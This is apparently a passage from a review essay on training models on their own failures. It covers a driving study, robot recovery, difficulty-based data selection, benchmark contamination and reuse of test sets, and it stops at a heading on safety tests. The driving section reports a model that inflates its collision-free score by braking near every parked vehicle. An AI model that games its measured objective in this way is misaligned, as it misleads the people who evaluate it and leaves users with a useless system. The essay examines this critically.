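Here, 2 of the 6 points gained come from extra training, 2 from new material, 1 from difficulty and 1 from targeting the model's own failures. Developers who knew only the scores before and after would attribute all 6 to targeting the failures. The runs also need a held-out test set. If the developers wrote training examples from failures on the same questions they use to report scores, the last run's training data would contain information about the test that the other runs' data lacks.

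Few experiments include all of these runs. The fine-tuning experiments in Logics-STEM don't include even the first, but He and colleagues did train on an untargeted dataset of equal size.

### A driving model and hidden pedestrians

The most thorough comparison comes from driving. Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained models that turn camera images into a planned path for a car. They wanted the models to cope with a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked vehicle, which never happens in their driving logs. They rebuilt real streets from the logs as 3D scenes and inserted the vehicle and the pedestrian. A rule-based program supplied the correct driving. Each scenario had a control with the same street and parked vehicle but no pedestrian.

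The scenarios fall into four bins by how long before a collision the pedestrian becomes visible, from 1.1 to 2 seconds. A car that travels at 4 metres per second, takes half a second to react and has d seconds before the collision must brake at 8/(4d − 3) metres per second squared to stop a metre short. The required deceleration is 1.6 metres per second squared when d is 2 and 5.7 when d is 1.1.

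After each round of training, they measured the share of scenarios in each bin where the model planned a path into the pedestrian. These failure rates make up the "failure map", which sets each bin's share of the next round's new scenarios:

q(b) = max{m(b), 0.05} / Σ_b′ max{m(b′), 0.05}

where m(b) is the failure rate in bin b. Like a minimum share for each category, the floor of 0.05 keeps every bin in the training data. Each later round has 400 new scenarios, so if the four rates are 60%, 40%, 20% and 2%, the last bin gets 16 of them instead of about 7.

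Luo and colleagues used 100 street scenes for training, 20 for development and 20 for a sealed test, with no driving log contributing scenes to more than one set. They used the development scenes to build the failure map and choose which checkpoint to keep. New scenarios and material from the same scenes made up a fifth of the training data, and ordinary driving made up the rest.

To test the quotas, they trained a model called ReCogDrive in six ways. Four runs shared a first round and differed in how they divided the new scenarios among the bins. The other two generated all their scenarios in advance and trained in a single stage. The table gives the collision-free rate on the sealed scenes, the share of 1,089 critical moments at which the planned path misses the pedestrian. The rate was 0.390 before the second stage.

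| How the new scenarios were chosen | 40,000 steps | 60,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure quotas, updated each round | 0.667 | 0.692 | 0.721 | 0.751 |
| Failure quotas, fixed after the first round | 0.667 | 0.692 | 0.723 | 0.723 |
| Equal quotas, several rounds | 0.667 | 0.691 | 0.691 | 0.691 |
| Random, several rounds | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.691 | 0.691 |
| Equal quotas, single stage | 0.627 | 0.667 | 0.675 | 0.695 |
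| Random, single stage | 0.640 | 0.676 | 0.676 | 0.676 |

Targeting accounts for about a sixth of the total improvement. Equal quotas over several rounds raised the rate by 0.301, and updated failure quotas raised it by 0.361. Targeting made no difference until after 60,000 steps. By then the runs without it had almost stopped improving, while the run with updated quotas kept improving.

The advantage is probably real, but the evidence for it is thin. The 95% interval for the score of 0.751 runs from 0.715 to 0.787, which excludes the scores of all four untargeted runs but includes the score of the run with a fixed map. That interval accounts for the choice of test scenes but not for random variation between training runs, and Luo and colleagues report only one score for each method. If the six runs were interchangeable, the two with failure quotas would take the top two places one time in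 15.

The comparison also doesn't separate failure from difficulty. The bins differ in how much time the car has to brake, so quotas that follow the failure rates may mostly favour the harder bins. The fixed map is close to a schedule based on difficulty alone, and it accounts for about half the advantage over equal quotas.

### Braking when nobody is there

Luo and colleagues then repeated the training without the control scenarios, and the collision-free rate rose from 0.751 to 0.944. The model had learned to brake near parked vehicles whether or not anyone was behind them. On streets with no pedestrian, it planned to drive 22% as far as the rule-based program did, down from 67% before.

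Two other changes that made the training worse also raised the collision-free rate. One dropped the checks that each generated scenario looked as intended, for example that the pedestrian was large enough to see. The other removed all ordinary driving data from the training.

| Training | Collision-free rate | Distance covered with no pedestrian | Brakes when the pedestrian appears | Error on ordinary driving |
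|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.751 | 67% | 16.5% | +5.4% |
| No control scenarios | 0.944 | 22% | 3.5% | +3.6% |
| No checks on scenarios | 0.804 | 62% | 9.5% | +4.3% |
| No ordinary driving data | 0.796 | 67% | 13.0% | +41.3% |

The failure measure counts only collisions with the pedestrian, so training that targets this measure alone can lower it by making the car hardly move, which makes the car useless. The car's behaviour on an empty street has a failure weight of zero, as do the successes that Q_fail leaves out.

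Ordinary replay didn't prevent this. The model trained without controls still got 80% of its data from normal driving, and its error on normal driving rose less than the full method's. Normal driving probably has few streets where a car passes close to a large parked vehicle, so the model could learn to stop there without getting worse elsewhere. The controls worked because they matched the failures in everything except the pedestrian. The system Forge similarly writes examples where a correction doesn't apply.

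A limit on unnecessary braking didn't catch the problem either. Luo and colleagues rejected any checkpoint that braked unnecessarily at more than 10% of the tested moments in the development scenes. The overcautious model's rate on the sealed scenes was 5%, because the measure covers only the first half-second of each plan.

These results also cast some doubt on the advantage of failure quotas. At 100,000 steps, the two models trained with failure quotas covered about 67% of the expected distance on empty streets, while the four untargeted models covered between 69% and 76%. The models with failure quotas were no more likely than the others to brake when the pedestrian appeared. Some of the gain from 0.69 to 0.75 may therefore come from more cautious driving.

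The collision-free rate means little on its own. LAW, another model in the study, scored 0.967 before second-stage training because it barely moved. Training lowered its score to 0.791 but raised the distance it covered on empty streets from 11% to 87%.

### Testing under the conditions of use

In the tests so far, the rule-based program drove the car, and the models only planned the next action at fixed moments. In a closed-loop test, the model drives, so each decision changes its later inputs.

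ReCogDrive also improved in closed-loop driving in simulation, where its pedestrian collision rate fell from 44% to 10%. Training raised the collision-free rate of a second model, AutoVLA, from 0.261 to 0.579 on planned paths, but its collision rate in closed-loop driving rose from 36% to 75%. Two more rounds of training, in which the model drove and the program supplied corrections at the places it reached, reduced the collision rate to 12%.

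In trials with a real van and a pedestrian dummy, ReCogDrive passed safely in 1 of 5 before the second stage and 4 of 5 after training on planned paths. After the additional closed-loop training, it passed safely in only 2 of 5, although that training had improved its results in simulation. Five trials are too few to rank the versions with confidence. Luo and colleagues compared failure quotas with equal and random quotas only on planned paths, so it is unknown whether the advantage of 0.06 would hold when the model drives.

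Chen had the same problem with the humanoid robot, whose failures in training differ from those in deployment. Some moments in a motion clip may be impossible under the random changes used in training. If the robot practices most where it fails in training, it keeps practicing these moments without improving and gets no extra practice on moments it fails only in deployment.

In an earlier version of the system, most late failures came from one clip, in which the robot rolls on the floor and jumps to its feet. When trained on this clip alone, the robot learned the motion quickly and then survived all 128 test runs. When it trained on all 40 clips, only about 1% of its practice runs started in the ten seconds before the difficult moment, which was too few. Raising this share to 10% eliminated the failures in 256 test runs. Four other remedies had made no difference, including giving the robot's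 model of its own physics more training data from the points of failure.

Chen also compared practice with and without the deployment tests, and set the criterion for success beforehand, which is rare in this literature. Late failures had to fall by at least 40% on average and in at least two of three training runs. With the tests, they fell from 23, 22 and 10 to 2, 10 and 2. Apart from the deployment tests, the final version's practice schedule already includes a term for failures in training. If the earlier version had the same term, both sets of runs used failures of some kind, so the improvement came from measuring failures under the right conditions. The effect was smaller in the final version, where late failures fell from 18 to 9, but that may be only because few were left to remove.

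### Extra steps and extra data

A study of a simulated robot arm shows how much a second stage can gain from extra training steps alone. In *FailPoint-X*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) recorded the robot's failures at household tasks and had a person take over partway through each one and finish the task. They then trained copies of the robot's model on different data for 12,134 steps each. They tested each copy from the middle of other failures by the original model and, separately, from the beginning of tasks.

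| Training data | Recovers from a failure | Succeeds from a normal start |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 22.2% | 43.9% |
| Old demonstrations | 22.5% | 46.2% |
| Human recoveries from failures | 51.9% | 14.0% |
| Equal mix of both | 45.3% | 27.5% |

More steps on old data raised the recovery rate by 0.3 points, while training on the recoveries raised it by 29.7, so extra training can't explain the gain. The first row also shows regression to the mean, because the unchanged model recovered from more than a fifth of its earlier failures when it tried again.

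Training on the new data lowered success from a normal start by 30 points, and mixing in an equal share of old demonstrations recovered less than half of that. Part of the loss occurred because the person moved the arm slowly and the model copied this, so many attempts ran out of time. A developer who retested only the failures would miss the decline, because success on those cases more than doubled.

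This experiment controls for extra steps but not for new data. Only the recoveries were new, so new demonstrations from normal starts might also have helped. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test this.

Huang and colleagues had even fewer controls. They used GRPO to train two language models on failures their search system had found, and mixed in questions the models had answered correctly to limit forgetting. Accuracy on a set of error-prone questions rose until the training set reached 150 to 200 questions and then dropped slightly, while accuracy on general benchmark questions stayed about the same. They suggest that the larger sets concentrated too much on a narrow range of failures.

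The gain could also come from the number of training steps, because every run made two passes through its data and so trained longer on larger sets. Huang and colleagues describe no run on the same number of random questions, so the results don't show that failures were better training data than other questions. Part of the gain may be regression to the mean.

### Hard, medium and random questions in reinforcement learning

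Several studies have compared ways of choosing existing questions by difficulty. These comparisons test part of the case for failure-driven training, because a question's difficulty for a model is the model's failure rate on it.

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, had models attempt each training question 5 or 10 times. They then trained with GRPO on the hardest 10%, the easiest 10%, 10% around the median, or a random 10%, with the same number of steps and attempts for each subset. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and a task that involves tracking objects as people swap them. The table shows the gain in accuracy, in percentage points.

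| Task | Model | Easiest | Medium | Hardest | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| GSM8K | Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 |
| Swapped objects | Qwen3-4B | 0.8 | −3.2 | 13.6 | −1.6 |
| Swapped objects | Qwen3-14B | 3.2 | 10.1 | 22.4 | 12.5 |
| Swapped objects | Phi-4 | 29.6 | 28.8 | 32.8 | 28.8 |

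The hardest questions gave the largest gain every time. Random selection is a more useful baseline than the easiest questions, which few developers would choose, though the paper emphasises the gap of about 30 points between hard and easy. On GSM8K, the hardest questions beat random selection by 1 to 5 points, and for Phi-4 and Llama the advantage is about the size that chance could produce on 1,319 test problems. The gaps on the other task are larger, but 10% of its training questions is only 12, so the result of random selection depends heavily on which 12 are drawn.

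The best result for failure targeting comes from a separate comparison in the same paper. Pikus and colleagues trained models either on only the questions with a pass rate below 25% or on all questions, for the same number of steps. The first set is close to what a binary failure weight would select. GSM8K accuracy was 92% with the low-pass-rate questions and 85% with all questions for Phi-4, 84% and 77% for Qwen3-4B, and 86% and 85% for Qwen3-8B. On the object task, training on the low-pass-rate questions helped two models and hurt the third.

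GRPO can still learn from the hardest questions, although it learns nothing from questions a model always fails. For Qwen3-4B, 34% of the steps on the hardest questions included both right and wrong attempts, compared with 19% for random questions and 4% for the easiest. Most questions in its hardest tenth probably had no correct answer in five attempts, since its pass rate was below 25% on 41% of a sample of GSM8K. But a question that a model fails five times can still have a pass rate of 10% or 20%, and pass rates rise during training.

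Mixed results don't fully explain the differences in gains. On GSM8K, medium questions also produced mixed results more often than random ones did, yet three of the four models gained less from medium questions than from random ones, and the fourth gained about the same. Random samples may also help because they include some hard questions and are more varied.

A 41% failure rate is also suspiciously high for an instruction-tuned model from 2025 on grade-school arithmetic. The checker extracted a final number and required an exact match, so the model may have answered some of the "hard" questions correctly but in the wrong form.

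Results on harder material vary. *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares training on 100,000 random science questions with training on 100,000 that the model solved in at most 6 of 8 attempts, or at most 4 of 8. A changing set of about 13,000 questions, with harder ones replacing those the model had mastered, beat the random set and matched the two filtered sets. So leaving out easy questions apparently helped, but also leaving out medium ones made little difference. By contrast, the earlier study of difficulty in RLVR found that easy and medium questions together worked best.

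*CircuitLens* (2026) offers a reason to expect such disagreements. It reports that choosing questions of intermediate difficulty can do worse than random selection on the hardest test problems. It also tests a score, almost unrelated to difficulty, for how strongly a problem engages certain circuits inside the model. With a 7-billion-parameter model and a varied pool of problems, low-scoring problems were better training data. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, high-scoring problems were better, and in a curated pool the score made no detectable difference. The value of a training problem therefore seems to depend on the model and on the other problems in the pool.

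### Difficulty in supervised fine-tuning

DART-Math, published by Yuxuan Tong and colleagues in 2024, was an early success in using difficulty to choose fine-tuning data. Developers often make training data by having a model attempt each problem many times and keeping the correct solutions, which leaves easy problems with far more solutions than hard ones. DART-Math had the model make more attempts at the hard problems. In one version every problem ended up with the same number of solutions, and in another the number grew with difficulty. Both generally gave better results than an ordinary dataset of similar size. Because the method corrects a shortage of solutions to hard problems that the usual procedure creates, these results don't show that hard problems deserve extra weight in a dataset without that shortage.

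Later tests of difficulty on its own have been less encouraging. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) compares five difficulty scores with random selection across several models and datasets. Random selection was consistently competitive and often the best. The best difficulty score varied by dataset but not by model. With most methods, accuracy stopped rising by the time they had used half the data, so these datasets contain a lot of repetition and choosing the hardest half adds little.

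*Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025) reports another negative result, from fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on between 1% and 15% of Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and responses. Choosing the examples with the highest "prompt loss", a measure of how badly the model predicts them, did not identify useful data. Similarly, in the fine-tuning experiment by Chen, Luo and colleagues, the high-loss half of each batch was hardly better than a random half.

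Methods that compare training examples with the target tasks have a better record. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025), most selection methods did no better when the pool grew from 200,000 examples to 5.8 million, although a larger pool gives them more good examples to choose from. One of the exceptions represents each example as a vector and picks those closest to examples of those tasks. It beat random selection by about two points on average when choosing hundreds of thousands of examples or more, even after counting the computation needed to choose them.

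*Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) briefly fine-tunes a model on a small set of target examples, then selects the training examples whose predictions change the most. With 8,192 examples, this lowered test loss more than random selection did, and more than choosing the examples the model was least certain about. It gave a small gain even when the training pool and the target came from the same dataset, where random selection should be hard to beat.

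Failure-driven training selects data using the test questions a model fails, which are both hard for the model and drawn from a set chosen to resemble the target. In supervised fine-tuning, the resemblance seems to be more useful than the difficulty. If so, the method's value depends on how well the test questions represent the target.

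## Using a test set as a stand-in for the target

Xu and colleagues' main theorem in Logics-STEM assumes that the evaluation distribution, Q, is close to the target, P*. The lemma behind it assumes only that Q covers the target and matches it around the model's failures. That condition is hardly easier to check, because finding where a model fails on the target requires questions from the target.

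How close Q has to be depends on how unevenly training changes the model. If Δ(x) is the change in accuracy on question x, then

change on P* = change on Q + Σ [P*(x) − Q(x)] · Δ(x)

Let δ be the share of probability that must move to turn Q into P*, and suppose accuracy changes by at most m on any question. The last term lies between −2mδ and 2mδ. If m is 10 points, a gain of 2 points on Q guarantees a gain on the target only when δ is below 10%.

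With a larger mismatch, the test score can rise while accuracy on users' questions falls. Suppose 80% of the test questions are contest problems and 20% are ordinary coursework, while users ask about coursework 90% of the time and contest problems 10% of the time. If the second stage raises accuracy on contest problems by 5 points and lowers it on coursework by 1, the test score rises by 3.8 points and accuracy on users' questions falls by 0.4.

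### Topic, difficulty, format and coverage

When every test question counts equally, a topic's share of Q depends on how many questions the benchmark's makers wrote about it. MATH-500 has almost 17 times as many questions as AIME 2025, but that ratio is not evidence of how often people need either kind of problem solved.

Difficulty can matter as much as topic. When choosing first-stage data, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, the model that Logics-STEM starts from, on each of two sets of 200,000 examples. One set favoured questions with long teacher responses, which tend to be hard, and the other also kept a share of questions with shorter responses. The harder set gave better scores on AIME 2025 (55.6% against 53.1%) and HMMT (36.9% against 34.4%), but worse ones on GPQA-Diamond (46.9% against 49.9%) and the science and mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice exam (75.8%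 against 79.2%). A developer's choice between the two sets would therefore have depended on whether they tested only on contests or only on science exams.

Format can cause failures that have little to do with knowledge. Xu and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on a dataset with only numeric answers. The model got much worse at replying with an option letter when asked to, and its scores on multiple-choice science tests fell. They think the same thing happened to Klear-Reasoner-8B, a competing model that scored 62.1% on GPQA-Diamond before reinforcement learning and 44.8% after it. These failures would not have appeared on a test set with only numeric answers.

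A benchmark can also leave out a whole kind of task. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested models on mathematics contests soon after they took place. OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 91% on four contests that ask only for a final answer, while the best models of the time scored just under 40% on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for proofs. If Q contains no proof problems, neither does Q_fail, however badly the model writes proofs.

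### The results of Logics-STEM

With a context limit of 64,000 tokens, the 8-billion-parameter Logics-STEM model scores 90.4% on AIME 2024, 87.1% on AIME 2025 and 74.8% on HMMT 2025. Most of its improvement over Qwen3-8B came before failure-driven training. Over ten benchmarks, Qwen3-8B averages 68.8%, the model after first-stage fine-tuning 81.2%, and the model after second-stage reinforcement learning 82.1%, so the second stage added about 1 of the 13 points gained.

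Xu and colleagues name AIME 2025, MATH-500 and MMLU (for which they cite MMLU-Pro) as sources of failures. In an experiment on different sources, they also name AIME 2024, HMMT and GPQA. They report final scores on all of these benchmarks, so questions used to test the model helped determine its training data. They also report scores on four benchmarks they don't name as sources: BeyondAIME, BRUMO 2025 (a contest at Brown University), R-Bench (graduate-level questions in many subjects) and the science and mathematics part of CMMLU, a Chinese multiple-choice exam. The table shows how many points each score changed between the first-stage model and the model after reinforcement learning.

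| Benchmark | Named as a source | Change at 32,000 tokens | Change at 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Yes | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AIME 2025 | Yes | +1.46 | +1.46 |
| HMMT 2025 | Yes | −0.42 | +3.33 |
| MATH-500 | Yes | +0.30 | −0.45 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Yes | +1.61 | +0.82 |
| MMLU-Pro (STEM) | Yes | +0.13 | +0.39 |
| BeyondAIME | No | +4.00 | +1.25 |
| BRUMO 2025 | No | +2.91 | −0.21 |
| R-Bench | No | −0.64 | +1.55 |
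| CMMLU (STEM) | No | +2.81 | +1.49 |
| Average of named sources | | +0.51 | +0.93 |
| Average of the others | | +2.27 | +1.02 |

If leaked test questions had produced the gains, the named sources should have gained more. On average, they gained less at both context limits. This is mildly reassuring, but it can't rule out leakage or show how much there was.

One reason is that the scores are noisy. Balunovic and colleagues estimate the variance of a score as p(1 − p)/N, where p is the accuracy and N is the total number of answers. HMMT has 30 questions and Xu and colleagues ran each one 16 times, so the standard error is about 2 points for each score and 2.9 for the difference between two models. The gain of 3.33 points is hardly larger than the standard error of the difference. It also equals one question in 30, so a single leaked problem could have produced it. The formula treats repeated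 attempts at a question as independent, so it probably understates the uncertainty about how the model would score on another year's contest.

The two groups of benchmarks also aren't independent. BeyondAIME and BRUMO contain contest problems much like those in AIME and HMMT, so practice aimed at one contest could produce real gains on the others. The benchmarks differ in how much room they leave for improvement. At the longer context limit, the MATH-500 score could rise by at most 1.15 points.

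It is also unclear which failures the headline model trained on. On all six benchmarks for which Xu and colleagues report both, its scores match those of a model trained only on science failures to two decimal places, so the two are almost certainly the same model. If so, none of the failures it trained on came from AIME or HMMT, and its score on GPQA, which did supply failures, rose by only 0.82 points.

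### Science failures and mathematics gains

That model comes from the experiment comparing questions written from science failures, such as those on GPQA, with questions written from failures on MATH-500, AIME and HMMT.

| Benchmark | First-stage model | GRPO baseline | Science failures | Mathematics failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 90.42% | 90.21% | 90.42% | 89.79% |
| AIME 2025 | 85.62% | 85.56% | 87.08% | 86.04% |
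| HMMT 2025 | 71.46% | 68.96% | 74.79% | 70.42% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 73.11% | 73.20% | 73.93% | 72.70% |
| MMLU-Pro (STEM) | 85.24% | 85.35% | 85.63% | 85.10% |
| CMMLU (STEM) | 86.82% | 86.82% | 88.31% | 87.27% |

After training on the set built from mathematics failures, the model scored slightly lower than it had after the first stage on two of the three contests that supplied those failures. The set built from science failures raised its score by 3.3 points on HMMT, a mathematics contest, but by less than one point on GPQA-Diamond, a science test. These results are evidence against the second stage improving the model only on problems similar to its failures, because each set should then have helped most in its own subject.

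The science questions may have improved something general, such as how long the model works before answering. The reward gave partial credit for longer reasoning, and HMMT, the hardest of the three contests, had the most room to improve. The document search may also suit science better, since a textbook chapter is more likely to contain a missing fact about chemistry than the trick behind a contest problem. The differences are also small enough that the pattern may be mostly chance.

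If the improvement is general, Q's mix of topics matters less, because the gains extend beyond the topics the model failed on. But we also have less reason to think that the failures mattered. New questions from randomly chosen science documents might have worked as well, and Xu and colleagues didn't try that.

### Leakage through similar questions

Contamination means that test questions, or something close to them, end up in the training data. Xu and colleagues removed any first-stage example that shared a sequence of 13 words with a benchmark question, or that matched one under MinHash, a method for finding near-copies. MinHash computes short fingerprints from a text's word sequences. When removing duplicates, Xu and colleagues used 24 fingerprints of 10 values each. If two texts have a fraction s of their combined word sequences in common, the chance that at least one fingerprint matches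 is

1 − (1 − s¹⁰)²⁴

which is 93% when s is 0.8, 50% when it is 0.7 and 2% when it is 0.5. So the method reliably catches light edits and misses most thorough rewrites.

Xu and colleagues describe quality filters for the second-stage data but don't mention comparing it with the benchmarks, though they may have done so. The second stage needs this check more than the first, because its search retrieves the documents most similar to a failed benchmark question. If any textbook or paper in the collection contains that question, or a version of it with a solution, the search will tend to rank it near the top, and the teacher will write new questions from it. This is a real possibility with public contests, since Balunovic and colleagues found that problems similar to 8 of the 30 in AIME 2025, and to one in HMMT 2025, were already online.

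Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, used the same kind of search to look for contamination. They embedded about 260 gigabytes of training data from Olmo 3, an open model, and had a language model judge whether the closest matches were "semantic duplicates", meaning training examples that state the same task as a test question in different words or contain what is needed to solve it. Among matches with a similarity above 0.8, 60% to 85% were duplicates. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the problems in a set from the contest site CodeForces.

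Ordinary filters missed most of these pairs. Removing examples that share 13 words in a row caught 6.1% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.1% of the MBPP pairs. All the methods tested caught 10.9% and 0.6% when combined. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), which describes a tool for searching very large text collections, also lists 36 cases that only inexact matching flagged.

Spiesberger and colleagues then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or rewritten versions of half of each of three benchmarks and tested it on the other half. The benchmarks were MBPP, MuSR (reasoning about short stories, such as murder mysteries) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles). For each, they also tested the model on a related benchmark as a control.

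| Benchmark | Unseen half, before | After exact copies | After rewritten versions | Control, before | Control, after rewritten versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.3% | 86.0–87.9% | 28.3% | 28.3–29.8% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 43.4% | 28.4–36.8% | 50.1% | 49.3–50.7% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 48.8% | 53.6% | 55.3% | 67.0% |

On MuSR, the model gained 20 points or more on questions it had never seen in any form, but gained nothing on the control. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization. The lack of gain is weak evidence, because the model scored close to chance on the control. The effect also varies between benchmarks. Rewritten puzzles didn't help with ZebraLogic, and rewritten MBPP problems helped more on the control than on MBPP itself.

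They repeated the MuSR test with duplicates at about the rate they had estimated for real training data, four per test question in every 10,000 examples. After ten passes, all three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than after training on clean data. For Olmo, part of this gap arose because the version trained on clean data got worse.

The usual remedy is to split a benchmark in half, find failures on one half, and report scores on the other. This prevents the model from memorizing the reported questions, but the model can still learn the habits of whoever wrote the benchmark. That is real progress if the target is more questions by the same authors, but most of the gain may not carry over if the target is reasoning in general.

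Training on other GPQA questions may also affect the GPQA scores in Logics-STEM. GPQA-Diamond is a subset of GPQA-Main, which was one of the first-stage sources. Even if the filter removed every Diamond question, about 250 other GPQA-Main questions may have remained. Training on them could have raised the scores both before and after reinforcement learning, so it doesn't explain the change between them.

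Direct contamination has larger effects. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one trained on 15,000 clean examples and the other on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six benchmarks. The contaminated version averaged 53.3%, compared with 42.5% for the clean one, and scored 40.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 21.7%. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025), a version of BART, a small model from 2019, scored 92% on a medical exam after training on public test sets, ahead of GPT-4o's 86%. Nothing in Logics-STEM resembles this, but if a second stage adds only 1 point on average, a very small leak could account for the whole gain.

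### Training on the test task

A model can also score higher on a test by learning what the test is like, without seeing anything close to its questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 56 language models without post-training. At equal pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. When the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same multiple-choice or mathematics examples before testing it, both gaps shrank to about half a point.

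The newer models had apparently already practised these kinds of task. Memorized test questions are a less likely explanation, because in an experiment with two other benchmarks, the newer models' advantage depended on the question format. They had a clear advantage when the questions listed the options and asked for a letter, but none when the test compared how probable each answer was as a continuation of the same question.

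Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable, rather than cheating. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) is stricter. It counts a model as contaminated if its training included the evaluation distribution, even deliberately, because the benchmark was meant to measure what models can do from a few examples. By that standard, failure-driven training on benchmarks is deliberate contamination.

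The adjustment that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose would also work for second stages. Developers could fine-tune the models from before and after the second stage on the same ordinary contest problems, then test both. If the gap between their scores disappears, the second stage mostly taught the model to take that kind of test.

### Using one test set many times

Developers who try many versions of a model and keep the one with the best test score will partly be choosing for luck. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied this problem in machine learning competitions. If someone fixes k models in advance and tests them on n questions, the chance that any score is off by more than ε is at most

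2k · exp(−2ε²n)

With 500 questions and 95% confidence, the possible error is about 6 points for one model and 8 points for 32 models. The number of models matters little here because the error depends on its logarithm.

The guarantee fails when each new model depends on earlier scores. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a competitor submits 400 lists of random answers. The competitor flips every answer in the lists that score below 50%, then combines all 400 lists by majority vote. The combined list should score about 69% on this test, but it would score 50% on any other test. With an ordinary leaderboard, the possible error grows with the square root of the number of submissions.

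Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reveals a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a margin of one percentage point, the published score can change only about 100 times, however many models people submit, so competitors learn little from small fluctuations.

Failure-driven training uses much more information than a score. If a model fails 13 of 500 questions, there are about 10²⁵ possible lists of failures. If each list could lead to a different second-stage model, the formula gives a worst-case error of 25 points, assuming that developers see only which questions the model failed. But they also use the questions' text to choose training data, so the formula offers no guarantee.

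Ordinary reuse of a test set seems to do much less harm than the worst case. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 small models and chose the best of 30 settings using either a validation set or the test set. The two methods gave the same test score in 41% of cases on one of their two image benchmarks and 48% on the other, nearly always because they had picked the same settings. In 20 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark, the average inflation was smaller than the variation between repeated runs, and rankings barely changed. When they trained on the test questions instead, accuracy was between 98.9% and 100%. Writing training data from failed test questions falls somewhere between tuning on the test set and training on it.

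Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, point to similar evidence from more than a hundred competitions but doubt that it extends to benchmarks with many separate scores. A model that isn't the best overall can still be the best on some combination of tasks, so even a cautious leaderboard has to reveal more. They tested this with deliberate attacks on four language-model benchmarks, using thousands of submissions. The gap between scores on the reused questions and on held-out ones reached 4.1 points in the worst tenth of trials, averaged over the benchmarks, when the attacker learned only of new records in the overall score. It reached 8.4 points when the attacker saw the task scores of every submission that no earlier one had beaten on all tasks. They leave open how often this problem arises in ordinary development. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't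 Overfit* (2026) surveys explanations for why reuse often does less harm than theory allows.

Even small inflation matters when the claimed gain is small. Xu and colleagues give HMMT scores for six reinforcement learning runs, which vary in their data, loss function and reward. The runs average 71.3%, compared with 71.5% for the first-stage model, and the headline model is the best of the six. If all six were equally good and each score had a random error of 2 points, the best would still score about 2.5 points above the average. On AIME 2025, the six runs average 85.5%, compared with 85.6% for the first-stage model, and the headline model is again the best. Some runs may really be better, since their designs differ, but much of the gain on these two contests could come from choosing the best run.

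### Separate sets for finding, choosing and reporting

A sound design keeps three sets of questions apart.

| Set | What developers use it for | What they may look at |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Finding failures and writing training data | Everything |
| Development | Choosing checkpoints, mixtures and settings | Scores |
| Sealed | Reporting the result | Nothing until they have fixed the model |

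Developers should assign all problems from the same source, such as a contest, a textbook or a customer, to the same set, because random assignment can put two versions of one problem in different sets. The driving study assigned whole logs and street scenes in this way. The discovery set also has to stay out of first-stage training. Old AIME problems would be a poor choice for Logics-STEM unless they were removed from its first-stage sources, which include a collection of them from 1983 to 2024. The model would otherwise have trained on many of these problems, so its remaining failures would be a poor guide to how it fails on new ones.

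Second-stage examples and their source documents then need checking against the development and sealed sets. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes one such check, which compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from benchmarks that include MATH-500 and AIME 2025, looking for exact matches, near-copies and tasks with the same meaning. Publishing the results of such checks would help readers judge the scores. In *Position*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should report how much their training and test data overlap, and note that most models have no public figures.

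The sealed set should come from the target where possible, for example from real users' questions with wrong answer keys corrected. Adding a benchmark by different authors, on which the model scores well above chance, would help detect shallow generalization, as would adding a contest held after training ends. *USA* (2026), on training language agents, uses the Harvard–MIT contest of February 2026 for this reason. Xu and colleagues published Logics-STEM in January 2026 and released the models from both stages, so anyone can compare them on problems written after they were trained.

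One contest has too few questions to detect a small difference between two models. If one model is right and the other wrong on 15% of a test's n questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about √(0.15/n) with one attempt per question. That is 7 points for 30 questions. Reducing it to 1 point, enough to detect a 2-point gain, takes about 1,500 questions. Repeated attempts reduce the error from chance variation in the models' answers, but not the error from testing a narrow range of questions.

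Once developers start learning from the model's failures on the sealed set, it becomes part of the discovery set, and they need new questions for the next report.

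## Training on failures found in safety tests

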